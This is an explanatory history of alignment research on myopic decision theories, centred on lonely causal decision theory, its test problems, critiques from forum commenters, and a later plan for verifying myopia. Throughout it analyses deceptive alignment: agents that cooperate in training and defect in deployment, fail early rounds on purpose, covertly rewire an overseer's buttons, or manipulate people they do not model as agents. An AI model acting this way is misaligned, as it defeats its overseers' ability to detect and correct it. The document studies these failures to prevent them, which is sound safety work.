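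After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory when asked directly. On a benchmark of 130 questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and 2 moved the other way. The training prompts were nearly pure examples of the dilemma, and the researchers expected the pressure in more realistic training to be weaker and noisier.

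This supports a later commenter's prediction about Xu and Hubinger's list. The commenter expected that reinforcement learning that compares individual actions would teach reward-seeking models to defect against their copies and refuse counterfactual muggings, at least if training includes similar situations. Selection among whole models, as in population-based training, might favor cooperation instead. The commenter was less hopeful about simulations. If the imagined simulators reward the same behavior that training rewards, training never penalizes a model for trying to please them. Self-modification also seemed hard to rule out, because a model that reasons for long enough may come to act on long-term values.

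Lonely causal decision theory, which followed in August 2021, was a more precise attempt to remove the unwanted reasoning.

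## August 2021: lonely causal decision theory

Xu and Hubinger had listed what a "dumb" decision theory should do, but had no rule that did all of it. In August 2021, Hubinger and another alignment researcher, Adam Shimi, proposed one in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. Under lonely causal decision theory, or LCDT, an agent decides as if its action cannot affect any agent's decision, including its own later ones. It can still plan years ahead for effects that don't come about through an agent's decision.

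Shimi and Hubinger wanted to forbid deception but had no satisfactory definition of it, and they doubted that overseers could recognize every instance in a system smarter than themselves. For example, an AI that paints may be able to copy an obscure picture more easily than anyone can detect the copying. They hoped that myopia could be a broader property that would rule out deception along with some harmless behavior. But they thought that none of Demski's definitions of myopia was strong enough to prevent deception, and Krueger and colleagues had shown that a discount rate of zero isn't enough. A time limit might help, but nobody knew how to choose one short enough to prevent deception and long enough for useful work.

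### The rule

LCDT works on a causal model, which is a set of variables with arrows running from causes to effects. The agent decides in four steps:

1. Take a causal model of the situation that marks every agent's decisions, including one's own later ones.
2. Follow each path of arrows from the present action to another marked decision, and cut the last arrow on the path.
3. Each of those decisions now lacks an input. Fill the gap by averaging over a fixed prior, meaning a set of probabilities for one's own present action.
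4. Choose the action with the highest expected utility in the altered model, as causal decision theory recommends.

In the simplest case there is one other agent. Let a be the present action, h the other agent's decision, and u(a, h) the expected utility when both have happened. A causal agent chooses a to maximize

Σₕ P(h | do(a)) u(a, h).

An LCDT agent with prior π maximizes

Σₕ [Σₐ′ π(a′) P(h | do(a′))] u(a, h).

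The part in square brackets doesn't contain a, so the other agent's decision has the same probability whatever the LCDT agent does. The action still matters through u(a, h), which covers effects that bypass the other agent.

Suppose a robot values an open door at 1 and can either ask a person to open it or stay silent. The person opens the door with probability 0.9 if asked and 0.1 otherwise. A causal agent compares 0.9 with 0.1 and asks. An LCDT agent whose prior gives each action a probability of 1/2 calculates 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for both, so it is indifferent, and if asking takes any effort it stays silent. It still predicts that speaking will make a sound, because it cuts only the causal link from the sound to the person's decision. It would push the door open itself if it could, since no other agent is on that path.

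A causal agent ignores what its act is merely evidence for. An LCDT agent also ignores some of what its act causes, but only when it is making a decision. The rest of the time, it can keep and improve an accurate model of the world, in which people do respond to requests. As Hubinger put it, the agent should know that the missing links exist but shouldn't care about them.

The prior makes no difference in the door example, because the two actions are equally good under any prior. It can affect a choice only if the agent directly influences a later event that another agent also influences, and the other agent's decision depends on the first agent's present action. Shimi and Hubinger admitted that they didn't know how an agent should compute this prior, but the prior didn't affect the choice in any of their test problems.

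The utilities in these problems are the agent's own, not rewards from a training process. LCDT is therefore a proposed definition of myopic cognition, and it does not specify what training would produce a model that reasons this way.

### Causal influence diagrams and counterfactual planning

In a comment on the post, Koen Holtman, a computing scientist and systems architect who does self-funded research on AI safety, connected LCDT to more formal work. Tom Everitt and others had studied causal influence diagrams, which are causal models that distinguish decisions from chance events and utilities. Researchers can use these diagrams to work out which parts of the environment an agent has an incentive to control, and can remove an incentive by removing a path from the diagram. Holtman's designs, called counterfactual planners, plan in a world model that their designers deliberately make inaccurate.

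On this account, an LCDT agent uses two models. Model B describes the agent's surroundings as accurately as possible, and model C is a copy of B with the links cut. The agent works out the best action in C and performs it in the real world. Cutting the links removes what one of the papers on influence diagrams calls an instrumental control incentive, a reason to influence something because doing so leads to higher utility. Shimi and Hubinger had written that LCDT's indifference to other agents' decisions was perhaps related to indifference corrigibility, the property from Hubinger's 2019 post. Holtman was sure it was, and pointed to mathematical work relating the two.

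The translation also showed that the definition didn't specify where model B comes from, how to find the agents' decisions in it, or whether the prior may take earlier events into account. These gaps cause no trouble in a small problem written out by hand, but they can in a learned world model, where one variable may stand for a whole room, including the vases, the conveyor belts and the people.

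### Iterated imitation

Shimi and Hubinger first tested decision theories on classic cases such as Newcomb's problem, but found that these cases didn't show how much capability an agent gives up to avoid deceiving anyone. They replaced the cases with problems modeled on training, two of which test for deception.

In iterated imitation, a person and an agent both choose between two actions in each of n rounds. In every round before the last, the agent knows what the person will do and gets 1 for matching it. A match in the last round is worth K. If the agent failed to match the person in every earlier round, the person copies the agent in the last round, which guarantees a match. Otherwise the person chooses at random, and the agent matches half the time.

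Honest matching is therefore worth (n − 1) + K/2 on average, and deliberate failure is worth K. With n = 4 and K = 10:

| Strategy | Rounds 1 to 3 | Round 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match honestly | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Fail deliberately | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Failing on purpose raises the total whenever K is greater than 2(n − 1), which is 6 here, so a causal agent that cares about the total does it. The early failures cause the person to copy the agent later, so the plan requires no simulation and no deal between similar reasoners. Causal decision theory had met most of the requirements on Xu and Hubinger's list, but it does not prevent a long-term plan that works by ordinary cause and effect.

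In the first round, an LCDT agent cuts the arrows from its action to its own later actions and to the person's last decision, so the remaining rounds are worth some amount c that doesn't depend on what it does now. Matching is worth 1 + c and failing is worth c, so it matches. It reasons the same way in the second and third rounds. In the fourth, the person chooses at random and the agent's action doesn't matter. The agent ends up with 8 points on average, 2 less than it could have had by failing.

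### Training and deployment

The other test for deception is closer to deceptive alignment. In its smallest version an agent goes through a training node and, if it is still running afterwards, a deployment node. It can't tell which node it is at, and it forgets the first before it reaches the second. At each node it cooperates or defects:

| | Defects | Cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Gets 1, and the run ends | Gets nothing and goes on to deployment |
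| Deployment | Gets 4 | Gets 0 |

Because the nodes look the same, the agent has to defect with the same probability p at both. If it fixes p in advance, its expected utility is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × p × 4 = 5p − 4p².

This is highest at p = 5/8, where it equals 25/16, or about 1.56. Always defecting is worth 1, and always cooperating is worth 0. So an agent with the best advance policy gets through training in 3 runs out of 8 and usually defects after that.

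Shimi and Hubinger gave the rate of defection as 1/3, but that is the answer to the absent-minded driver problem, from which they adapted theirs. The driver can't tell two exits apart and gets 0 for leaving at the first, 4 for leaving at the second and 1 for passing both. Leaving with probability p at each exit has an expected payoff of 4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)², which is highest at p = 1/3. The error doesn't affect their argument, which requires only that a causal agent sometimes cooperates in training.

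They said it is difficult to analyze what a causal agent does here, because the agent has to decide how likely it is to be in training, and that depends on how often it cooperates. Under one natural way of assigning the probabilities, a defection rate of 5/8 is stable. An agent with this rate visits the training node in every run and the deployment node in 3/8 of runs, so it assigns a probability of 8/11 to being in training. Defecting now is worth 8/11 × 1 + 3/11 × 4 = 20/11. Cooperating now earns nothing in deployment, but in training it leads to the deployment node, where the agent defects with probability 5/8, so it is worth 8/11 × 5/8 × 4 = 20/11. Because the two values are equal, the agent has no reason to change its rate.

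In training, the agent's action goes through an overseer. An LCDT agent cuts the arrow from its action to the overseer, so it treats the training node as worth some amount c whatever it does there. If q is its probability of being in training, defecting is worth qc + 4(1 − q) and cooperating is worth qc. As long as q is less than 1, defecting is better, so the agent always defects and gets 1. If it were certain of being in training, it would be indifferent.

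An aligned agent would cooperate at both nodes, but the problem takes the agent's utilities as given, and they favor defection. With those utilities, an agent that always defects is preferable because it also defects in training, where its developers can see it. In the comments, Hubinger described the aim as an agent that defects in deployment if and only if it defects in training. Developers could then correct the agent until it behaved well in training and rely on it to behave the same way afterwards. LCDT was supposed to serve the same purpose as verified myopia in the 2019 argument, and it leaves developers to correct a wrong objective.

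### The other test problems and the rejected variants

Most of the remaining problems test whether an agent can still do useful work. In the basic imitation problem, for example, a person takes one action with probability 1/4 and another with probability 3/4, and the agent should choose the more likely one. Several problems have a version in which the agent can first rewrite its own decision algorithm.

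| Problem | Wanted result | Causal decision theory | LCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate a person, or HCH | Choose the likeliest action | Yes | Yes |
| Seek approval that a formula computes | Choose the approved action | Yes | Yes |
| Seek approval that a person gives | Choose the approved action | Yes | No, it is indifferent |
| Imitate a person, with the option to rewrite itself | Leave itself alone | Yes | Yes |
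| Imitate HCH, with the option to alter itself and its model of HCH | Leave both alone | No | Yes |
| Iterated imitation | Match in every round | No | Yes |
| Training and deployment | Always defect | No | Yes |

A causal agent that can alter its own model of HCH will do so if that makes the task easier, for instance by making the modeled HCH always give the same answer. This is the blank-answer problem again, but inside the agent. An LCDT agent doesn't expect rewriting itself to have any effect, because every consequence goes through a later decision. It is therefore indifferent to rewriting itself, and Shimi and Hubinger assumed that an indifferent agent does whatever takes the least effort, which is nothing. If that assumption holds, LCDT has the last property on Xu and Hubinger's list, which causal decision theory lacks.

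Shimi and Hubinger had intended to present a family of myopic decision theories, but the others turned out worse than LCDT. One variant cuts a path only after it has passed through N other decisions, so that N = 0 gives LCDT and larger values come closer to causal decision theory. Even at N = 1, the agent fails both tests for deception and rewrites itself in most of the problems that allow it. In another variant, the agent assumes that no agent can influence any other, so it can't make sense of HCH, which consists of people who consult one another. They also tried two paranoid versions, in which the agent expects everyone else to make whatever decision is worst for it. An agent trying to match a person's choice then expects the person to choose at random, so it again has no reason to prefer one action to another.

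### What an LCDT agent can be used for

Shimi and Hubinger acknowledged that their agent "cannot even ask a human to open a door for it". It also can't learn from a person's approval in the ordinary way. Holtman considered a standard reinforcement learning problem in which a person in the agent's environment gives the rewards. An LCDT agent rates every policy equally good in that problem, so it doesn't respond to the rewards. It may do well if the rewards come from a sensor that nobody has marked as an agent. It then also has less reason to manipulate bystanders into helping it, because it doesn't predict how they would react.

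Shimi and Hubinger intended a narrower use, in which the agent simulates HCH. The agent's utility then depends only on how closely its next answer matches the answer HCH would give. The agent's decision affects its own answer without going through any other agent, and it doesn't affect HCH's answer. LCDT therefore has no causal links to cut in this problem, and the agent decides just as a causal agent would. If HCH is both capable and safe, so is a faithful simulation of it. Hubinger argued that an LCDT agent with a reasonably accurate model of HCH would end up aligned, and he knew of no other decision theory for which that was true.

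Shimi was less confident that HCH itself would be free of deception. He thought LCDT would be of some use even if HCH was deceptive, because an agent that only simulates a deceiver has no motive of its own to hide how the simulation works. The post adds that the simulation should be easier to understand than a network trained to act like HCH. Joe Collman, who raised many of the objections to LCDT in the comments, didn't see why. The agent could run HCH without understanding it, so its causal model could consist of an input, a black box labeled HCH and an output. Shimi answered that a causal model at least shows which part represents the person and what causes what, whereas a network may spread both over all its parameters. Collman shared the intuition but noted that any such benefit would come from having a tidy causal model and owe little to LCDT itself.

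A similar question arises about where the model of HCH comes from. If designers already have a good one, they could run it directly, and LCDT adds little. If the agent has to learn the model, most of its capability comes from a learning process that LCDT doesn't govern, and the argument that LCDT agents don't deceive doesn't cover it.

### The burned kite

Collman's main objection was that an agent can't consistently believe that it influences no one. In his example, an LCDT agent can remark on the weather or burn a person's kite, and the person can then move the kite left, move it right or gesticulate angrily. If the agent's prior gives burning the kite a probability of 10%, it must believe that the person has a 90% chance of being able to fly the kite, whether or not the agent has just burned it. Nearly everything an agent does changes what somebody can do later. Collman concluded that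 the agent must either think its actions have no effects at all or hold contradictory beliefs, such as being almost certain that a kite is gone and fairly sure that its owner is still flying it.

Hubinger accepted the contradiction and asked what harm it would do, since it exists only at the moment of decision and doesn't interfere with learning. Holtman preferred "weird" to "incoherent". In the altered model, the person goes through the motions of flying a kite with no kite on the string. A causal model always produces a score for each action, so the calculation won't fail, but the scores may be poor guides to the real world.

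Collman gave an example in which LCDT's choice depends on how the agent's causal model is drawn. An agent is deciding whether to delete itself to free some memory. If its model has an arrow straight from "delete" to "free memory", deleting looks worthwhile, because the agent assumes that its later self will keep giving the same answers regardless. If the arrow runs through "memory used by the later self", and that variable counts as part of an agent, the agent cuts the arrow and sees no point in deleting itself. Both diagrams accurately describe the same computer, and ordinary causal decision theory would lead to the same choice with either one.

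Suppose that in the kite example the agent gets 0.1 from the warmth of the fire and 5 if the person flies the kite, which the person will certainly do if it is still there. A causal agent compares 0.1 for burning the kite with 5 for leaving it, and leaves it. An LCDT agent with the 10% prior thinks that the person will fly the kite with probability 0.9 whether or not the agent burns it. It therefore compares 4.6 for burning the kite with 4.5 for leaving it, and burns it, even though almost all of its utility comes from the person flying the kite. Collman expected that LCDT agents would behave unacceptably with almost any goal, because they accept any amount of harm that runs through other agents in return for a tiny gain that doesn't depend on those agents.

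Hubinger replied that this is acceptable because the agent will do such things in training, where developers can correct them. Collman agreed that LCDT seemed to prevent deception, but asked how developers would get an agent that consistently did the right thing. Hubinger answered that an agent with the goal of imitating HCH would have no reason to burn anything or delete itself, because HCH wouldn't. That is a fair reply for that one goal, but it means the case for LCDT depends almost entirely on simulation.

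### Rewired buttons

An agent can defeat a person's purpose without changing the person's decision. Collman imagined someone about to press button A or button B, and an agent that swaps the buttons' wires. The agent takes the person's choice as given but changes what each button does. LCDT permits this because the path from the agent to the wires doesn't go through anyone's decision. If the agent wants the effect of B and expects the person to press A with probability 0.8, swapping the wires raises its chance of success from 0.2 to 0.8.

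Shimi hadn't thought of this case. His first reaction was that it counts as open defection rather than deception, because an agent that thinks it can't affect its overseers has no reason to hide the wires from them. Collman agreed that the agent wouldn't spend effort on hiding the swap, but said it would have no reason to reveal it either. If developers train against every swap they notice, the agent will be left with the ones they miss. Collman granted that active efforts to deceive are the greater worry. His point still weakens the claim that an LCDT agent behaves well in deployment if it behaves well in training, because any misbehavior that overseers miss in training passes for good behavior.

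### What the agent expects of its later self

LCDT doesn't rule out long-term plans. Shimi and Hubinger gave the example of an agent that starts to build a paperclip factory because it expects its later self to carry on. The agent assumes it can't influence its later self's decision, but it can still leave a half-built factory behind, because no agent's decision comes between the first step and that result. Suppose the first step lowers the agent's utility by 1, a finished factory adds 10, and the agent's prior gives its later self a probability r of finishing the work. Starting has an expected utility of 10r − 1, so the agent starts whenever r is above 10%.

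Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, described the dilemma this creates. If designers give the agent a prior that it will do nothing after the present moment, it won't begin any plan that takes more than one step. But useful thinking also takes many steps, such as gathering background knowledge and considering a question from several sides, so the agent won't begin that either. If the prior is instead that the agent will go on deciding much as it does now, it can think things through, but it can also make long-term plans again.

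Shimi confirmed that Byrnes had understood the factory correctly, but said he didn't know how to settle where the prior should come from. He thought the worry about capability was fair for an agent that has to solve problems directly, but less serious for one that simulates HCH.

Holtman looked for a case in which the prior itself leads to deception. A soccer-playing agent shoots better to the left, so a goalkeeper who knows this moves left, and the agent then does best by kicking right. Holtman suggested a random prior, which would remove the advantage of doing something unexpected. Shimi pointed out that a goalkeeper who has to move before the kick isn't influenced by it, so there is no link for LCDT to cut and the prior isn't used. Holtman conceded this and said the example would need repeated games, in which the goalkeeper learns from earlier kicks. Even then, Shimi didn't regard it as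 deception, because the agent's kick openly shows what it wants.

### Agents that nobody has marked

All the guarantees of LCDT depend on what the causal model marks as an agent. If the model represents a person as a mechanism made of many parts, none of them marked as an agent, an LCDT agent is free to deceive that person. A forum user called eg suggested it might reason that it could never influence an agent, but that it had found inputs to "deterministic biological neural nets" that make things it wants happen. It might also decide to change a few logic gates in a processor while believing that it could never influence its later self. Shimi answered that the cut should apply to the modeled agent as a whole even when the model splits it into parts, but he had no method for ensuring this.

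Shimi and Hubinger hoped that a learned world model might mark agents by default. Language models have to reproduce a lot of text about people and their intentions, so they may already have a concept of an agent. Another idea was to have the system imitate how people attribute beliefs and goals to things. People do this too readily, but for LCDT it is safer to mark too many things as agents than too few. Holtman thought that even imperfect marking would prevent some kinds of manipulation. One reason for doubt is that if training rewards results, it may favor world models that leave people unmarked, because the agent can make use of unmarked people.

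The need for marks also causes a problem in the one application that Shimi and Hubinger were relying on, which is simulating HCH. An accurate simulation of HCH will probably contain parts that count as agents. When an LCDT agent considers an adjustment to its simulation, it ignores every effect that runs through those parts, so it will often be wrong about what the adjustment does. Collman argued that this problem has no easy fix, because a test for agents that excludes a computation answering every question exactly as HCH would is too narrow to protect real people.

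Hubinger called this a real concern, but said it arises only if the agent runs other agents internally, and that LCDT would lead it to look for a way to simulate HCH that doesn't involve any. That might be safer if it can be done, though it might be impossible to do efficiently. He said the problem arises because an LCDT agent has to break its own decision into smaller computations and know which to mark, and he noted that all versions of causal decision theory have trouble with this. Collman added that an agent that never aims to create other agents can still create them by accident, and that an agent indifferent to what happens to agents can't also take care to avoid making any. He suggested a hierarchy in which each LCDT agent may influence LCDT agents of higher levels but no other agents, though he doubted that it would work.

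In a later discussion, Hubinger still valued LCDT as a demonstration that specifying myopia is no harder than specifying what an agent is. Collman thought LCDT removes the incentives it was designed to remove, but expected it to be too broken to do anything useful.

### A thousand copies

Another commenter, who credited the idea to James Lucassen, raised the simulation problem again. Someone malicious could run 1,000 copies of an LCDT agent and reward each copy for a particular action. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the original or any of the copies, it assigns a probability of 1,000/1,001 to being a copy and may act to get the reward. Cutting links to agents doesn't help, because the reward can come from a very simple program that checks the agent's action, and no reasonable test would classify that program as an agent. The commenter suggested that a fix would require better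 priors or a different decision theory. LCDT therefore doesn't solve Xu and Hubinger's problem of anthropic uncertainty, and the commenter noted that the same trick could make an LCDT agent act non-myopically in the training-and-deployment problem.

### Whether this is myopia

One commenter found it strange to call an LCDT agent myopic when it still plans for the future and ignores only its effects on other agents. Shimi suggested "selective myopia" or "agent myopia" instead, which the commenter thought were better but still misleading. The objection is correct if myopia means caring only about the near future, as the paperclip factory example shows. But an LCDT agent is myopic in the broader sense that it ignores some consequences of its choices, and LCDT is an unusually exact case of what Demski called partial agency.

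Another reader asked how a system that imitates HCH could be myopic, since HCH thinks about the long term and an imitator has to follow that thinking. Shimi replied that the simulator may reason about distant consequences to work out what HCH would say, but does not try to influence them. If HCH would give a deceptive answer, the simulator will give it too, but it won't add any deception of its own.

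### Checking a model for LCDT

Shimi and Hubinger also asked whether LCDT would let an overseer check that a model is myopic, which was the purpose of the 2019 proposal. They thought it might, if there were first a clean way to mark agents. The overseer would check whether the model decides by something like LCDT and whether its causal model, with agents marked, is acceptable. Both checks are needed, because a model can apply LCDT perfectly to a causal model that does not mark the overseer as an agent, and then deceive the overseer. They warned that the test would also reject some models that are myopic in a different way.

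They also mentioned building LCDT on top of a learned world model instead of hoping to find it in a trained network. Developers would then know the decision rule because they had written it, but they would still have to search the learned model for people it doesn't represent as agents.

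## Late 2021 to 2023: why work on verifying myopia slowed

Three months after the LCDT post, Hubinger published a complete plan for making advanced AI safe, with verified myopia at its center. He wrote *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021) in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *Functional Decision Theory*, whose pessimism about humanity's chances he largely shared. "Prosaic" AI means AI built with current machine learning methods. Hubinger expected the details of his plan to be wrong, and claimed only that nothing in it was fundamentally impossible. It has eight steps:

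1. Describe a simple, natural class of agents that can do everything people want from advanced AI but never act deceptively.
2. Find a test that shows whether a model belongs to this class, provided that the model isn't deceptive.
3. Find a training procedure that keeps a model in the class.
4. Use the test to steer very early training into the class, before the model is capable of deception.
5. Train the model further with the procedure from step 3, for any task.
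6. Look for situations in which it fails, and retrain it.
7. Persuade the leading AI lab to work this way, and expect the others to copy it.
8. Use the resulting systems to design the next generation, and to end the period in which a smaller lab could still build a misaligned one.

Hubinger expected the class in step 1 to consist of myopic agents. The middle steps work like a proof by induction, since the model starts in the class and no update moves it out of the class. The test therefore never has to work on a deceptive model. Hubinger thought that testing a deceptive model would run into fundamental obstacles. He guessed that the test would still be the hardest part of the plan, followed by persuading the leading lab.

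One commenter saw a gap in step 3. Hubinger had suggested that the model could use the test to help carry out its own training. But each update produces a more capable successor, and the test is reliable only if that successor isn't deceptive. The commenter asked why myopia was needed if the model could establish this in some other way. In 2019 Hubinger had hoped to catch a loss of myopia before deception began. Elsewhere he added that this requires a buffer, so that no single update takes a model from myopia to deception. A wider buffer is safer but excludes more models that are harmless, some of which may perform better.

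In the same month, Hubinger published a general method for judging such plans. *Notes on How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* explains that he proposed telling a "training story" for each plan, which has to specify what sort of model the developers want and why their training would produce it. Myopia belongs in the first part, as a training goal. Hubinger used this division repeatedly in the debate below his plan, where he argued that safe myopic agents exist and left how to train them to the later steps.

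### Whether a myopic agent can do far-sighted work

Yudkowsky compared step 1 to the mice's plan to put a bell on the cat, because everything else is easy to discuss once that step is assumed. Hubinger thought step 1 would be one of the easiest. They argued about designing a nanosystem (molecular-scale machinery) as an example of something powerful enough to end the danger from other AI projects. Yudkowsky said that such a design must have the right effects over hours and days, so producing it is far-sighted work even if no part of the system is far-sighted, just as a computer can plan although its transistors don't.

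The forum user TekhneMakre described this as a conservation law. If an AI's plans reliably bring about particular distant consequences, the AI must have reasoned about distant consequences. Yudkowsky and Hubinger both endorsed this version, but Hubinger didn't think it counted against his position. He was restricting only the agent's goal, which concerns its own next action, and not what the agent could reason about. An LCDT agent that simulates HCH is restricted in the same way.

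(Another commenter, Donald Hobson, doubted that the AI had to supply the far-sighted part at all. Engineers could use brute-force search to find the arrangement of 100 atoms that best transmits torque, do the same for a logic gate, and then build from those parts themselves.)

A commenter, dxu, pressed the objection further, presenting what dxu took to be Yudkowsky's view. dxu argued that HCH's useful planning and any deception come from the same kind of reasoning, so an imitation good enough to reproduce the planning will also reproduce the deception. An imitation too crude to reproduce the deception will probably lose the planning too. Hubinger agreed that imitating a deceiver produces deception, and said that developers should therefore imitate something that doesn't deceive. They can't run HCH itself because it is far too inefficient.

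Steve Byrnes offered a reading of Hubinger's position without taking a side. In this reading, a model that copies a person step by step adopts the person's plans for the person's own world. It has no plans of its own for the training run, which is what deception in Hubinger's sense is about. Byrnes noted an exception for an imitated process so clever that it realizes it is running inside a model and tries to get out.

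The safety of HCH therefore remained a separate assumption, as it was in 2019. So did its power, and Hubinger doubted that HCH was capable enough to design a nanosystem. He suggested giving a myopic agent a stronger goal, such as finding the hypothesis with the highest value of

(HCH's prior for the hypothesis) × (probability of the data if the hypothesis is true).

Suppose HCH gives one hypothesis a prior of 0.2 and another 0.01, and the data have a probability of 0.001 under the first and 0.1 under the second. Multiplying each prior by the probability of the data gives 0.0002 and 0.001, so the agent reports the second hypothesis, which HCH had considered unlikely. The agent can therefore use data to learn things that HCH wouldn't have guessed. Hubinger thought this goal was safe only for a myopic agent, but dxu thought it only moved the problem back a step.

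Yudkowsky also objected to imitation itself. He argued that someone would build dangerous AI by easier means long before anyone could make a faithful copy of a person, here called Bob, and that imperfect copies would kill everyone if they were scaled up to do vast amounts of work. Hubinger accepted this as a fair reply to plain imitation, because a model that merely behaves like Bob probably has some other objective that happens to produce similar behavior. He wanted a model that actually tries to match Bob, which brings the argument back to the test in step 2.

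TekhneMakre doubted that any natural agent of this kind existed, arguing that an imitator of HCH must understand distant consequences to give the right answers. By default, a system that understands them will come to want some of them, and a system that wants them will almost certainly deceive. Hubinger agreed that this would happen by default but not that it had to, and asked how a model that only wanted to imitate him would end up deceiving anyone. TekhneMakre conceded that it plausibly wouldn't, but thought such a model was so unnatural that it was "barely even logically consistent". In TekhneMakre's view, imitating someone well already requires a lot of strategic thinking, very close to the kind that people fear.

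### Myopia compared with obedience

Richard Ngo asked why it should be easier to point a model at "imitate HCH" than at "do what the human wants". The worry, as in the 2020 discussion of his own post, was that a model might adopt HCH's long-term goals instead of the goal of imitating it. Hubinger admitted that training on imitation alone would most likely produce a model with the wrong objective, which was why the plan had further steps. Ngo looked through those steps and still didn't see why myopia was much more natural than obedience.

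Hubinger argued that, if capability doesn't matter, people already know how to build a myopic optimizer, but nobody knows how to build one that obeys humans at any level of capability. This is a real difference, but the plan requires a myopic agent that is as capable as its competitors, and nobody had built one either.

His other reason was that LCDT reduces the problem of specifying myopia to specifying what an agent is. If describing an agent takes K bits, describing an LCDT agent takes only slightly more. Hubinger suspected that a more natural definition of myopia would need fewer bits, and he didn't expect the final one to look much like LCDT. The argument sets an upper limit on how complex myopia is, but nobody knew K, and Shimi and Hubinger had found no reliable way to mark agents in a learned world model. The argument also assumes that LCDT works. Hubinger wrote that LCDT definitely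 solved the problems of acausal trade, self-modification and far-sighted helpers, but the case of the thousand simulated copies had already shown that someone with long-term plans could still exploit an LCDT agent.

### How complex a myopic imitator is

The number of bits needed to describe a model matters because training tends to favor simple solutions. In *How complex are myopic imitators?* (2022), Vivek Hebbar, mentored by Hubinger, tried to calculate whether a myopic imitator is simpler than a deceptive model that would do equally well in training.

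Hebbar first needed a definition of myopia that a model could meet while predicting a far-sighted target. He treated a model as a program that generates candidates and then uses evaluators to choose among them. An evaluator is a "decision point" if the candidate it chooses could become the model's final output, and the model is myopic if no decision point uses long-term consequences to choose. Suppose a model predicts how a manager will answer a question by simulating the manager comparing five-year plans. The evaluator that ranks the plans can consider long-term consequences without making the model non-myopic, because it is part of the simulated manager. The evaluator that ranks possible answers by how much they sound like the manager is a decision point, so the model is myopic only if this evaluator ignores long-term consequences.

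This is a more exact version of the distinction Hubinger drew in the debate. It requires candidate answers to be cleanly separated from all other information in the model. Hebbar suggested that if the two blend, one might still estimate how much of the output comes from myopic evaluators.

The calculation rests on a simplified picture of training. Pre-training on a large dataset gives the model a library of functions that describe the world. Fine-tuning on a task then adds a short program that calls those functions, and an interpreter inside the model runs it. Training selects this program at random from those that fit the fine-tuning data perfectly and stay within limits on length and running time. Each extra bit of length roughly halves a program's chance of being selected, as in the Solomonoff prior.

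Functions that the model uses often get short names. Naming a function x costs about

−log₂(references to x / all references)

bits, so a function that accounts for one reference in 1,024 costs 10 bits, and one that is half as common costs 11. This helps imitators. Any good model of the world needs a function that predicts how people respond to things, so an imitator can consist of little more than a call to that function, with the context, the person and the question filled in.

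It also means that the training data can change which program is most likely. Hebbar considered a program made of four 15-bit parts, 60 bits in all. If people often discuss that program online under its own name, the model will have a much shorter pointer to it. A 20-bit pointer makes the program 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as likely.

A program that makes mistakes needs a list of corrections, which counts toward its length. Suppose an honest imitator takes 50 bits and needs 30 bits of corrections, while a deceptive program takes 70 bits and needs none. The deceptive program is 10 bits shorter, so training favors it by about a thousand to one. If the corrections take only 10 bits, training favors the imitator by the same ratio. Hebbar didn't allow the list to be compressed, because a compressed list amounts to another algorithm, which might not be myopic. For the same reason, he warned that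 forcing a network to use a safe but imperfect function doesn't stop the network from adding an unsafe one to correct the errors.

Among the programs that Hebbar compared, a myopic imitator usually did best. One of the two leading programs imitated people, though it sometimes lost because it couldn't exploit a flaw in how training measures success. The other, also myopic, predicted the contents of the training set. In some cases it behaves terribly on anything new, so a myopic program can do best without being safe.

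Hebbar was "quite confident" that his assumptions don't hold for current networks and considered the method more valuable than the result. One assumption also fits badly with Hubinger's plan. Hebbar supposed that only a program's simplicity matters, not the route training takes to reach it. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* explains that if the route matters, interventions early in training can strongly affect the final model. If it doesn't, researchers can reason from simplicity alone, but they have less hope of steering the model early. Step 4 of the plan is an early intervention, so Hebbar's result can't support the plan as it stands, because the assumption that makes his calculation possible also makes step 4 less likely to work.

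### What researchers published afterwards

The number of posts about myopia did not fall immediately after 2021. LessWrong's list of posts tagged "Myopia", as it stood in December 2025, gives these counts:

| Year | Tagged posts | Titles that mention GPT or language models |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10 | 0 |
| 2020 | 6 | 1 |
| 2021 | 6 | 0 |
| 2022 | 8 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6 | 3 |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 3 | 0 |

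The tagged posts changed subject before their number fell. Most attempts to define myopia or find a decision theory for it date from 2019 to 2021, and Hebbar's February 2022 post is the last substantial new attempt on the list. By 2023, half of the tagged posts mentioned language models in their titles. All three posts from 2025 concern a single training method.

These counts are rough because people sometimes tag posts long after they appear. In May 2025, LessWrong's "Myopia" list lacked one post from 2023 and two from earlier in 2025 that were on it by December. But late tagging probably doesn't explain why the topic stayed so small. In August 2026, LessWrong had 46 posts tagged "Myopia", compared with 384 on deceptive alignment, 771 on AI control and 1,493 on interpretability.

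Individual authors had left the topic earlier. Demski wrote six of the 16 tagged posts from 2019 and 2020, but his last tagged post is from February 2020. Hubinger's agenda for verifying myopia was an unfinished draft from about 2020. Others published it in July 2022 and wrote that it had been halted and that his views had since shifted.

Hubinger's next major post on deception was *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, published in August 2022. The 2021 plan had been designed so that nobody would need to study a deceptive model. *Monitoring for deceptive alignment* instead recommends trying to produce deception, or at least its precursors, in actual models, so that developers can switch training methods if one turns out to cause it. For instance, training on human feedback might lead to deception where pre-training does not.

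### Possible explanations

Researchers openly described several of the obstacles. It is an inference, though, that these were what made them stop.

The lack of a definition is well documented. Xu and Hubinger shared Demski's doubts, writing in 2021 that it was unclear precisely what myopic cognition is. Hebbar couldn't tell whether an LCDT agent counted as myopic under his own definition. But Hubinger was optimistic about this problem in November 2021, so it probably wasn't what discouraged him then.

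He was more worried about the test, which still lacked the transparency methods it had needed since 2019. Without them, a definition might have been useful as a target for later research, but it couldn't have made any model safer.

In March 2021, a reader of *Open Problems with Myopia* had asked about getting around this with training procedures that encourage myopia in models nobody can inspect. Hubinger replied that doing this through behavioral incentives was likely to be "extremely difficult, if not impossible", at least without a better understanding of what training favors. He cited the unit tests by Krueger and colleagues, and preferred to reward a model for how it reasons. To do that, an overseer has to know what myopic reasoning looks like inside a network, so this alternative also depended on the two missing pieces. This combination is the best-supported explanation because Hubinger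 identified each part of it himself before the work slowed.

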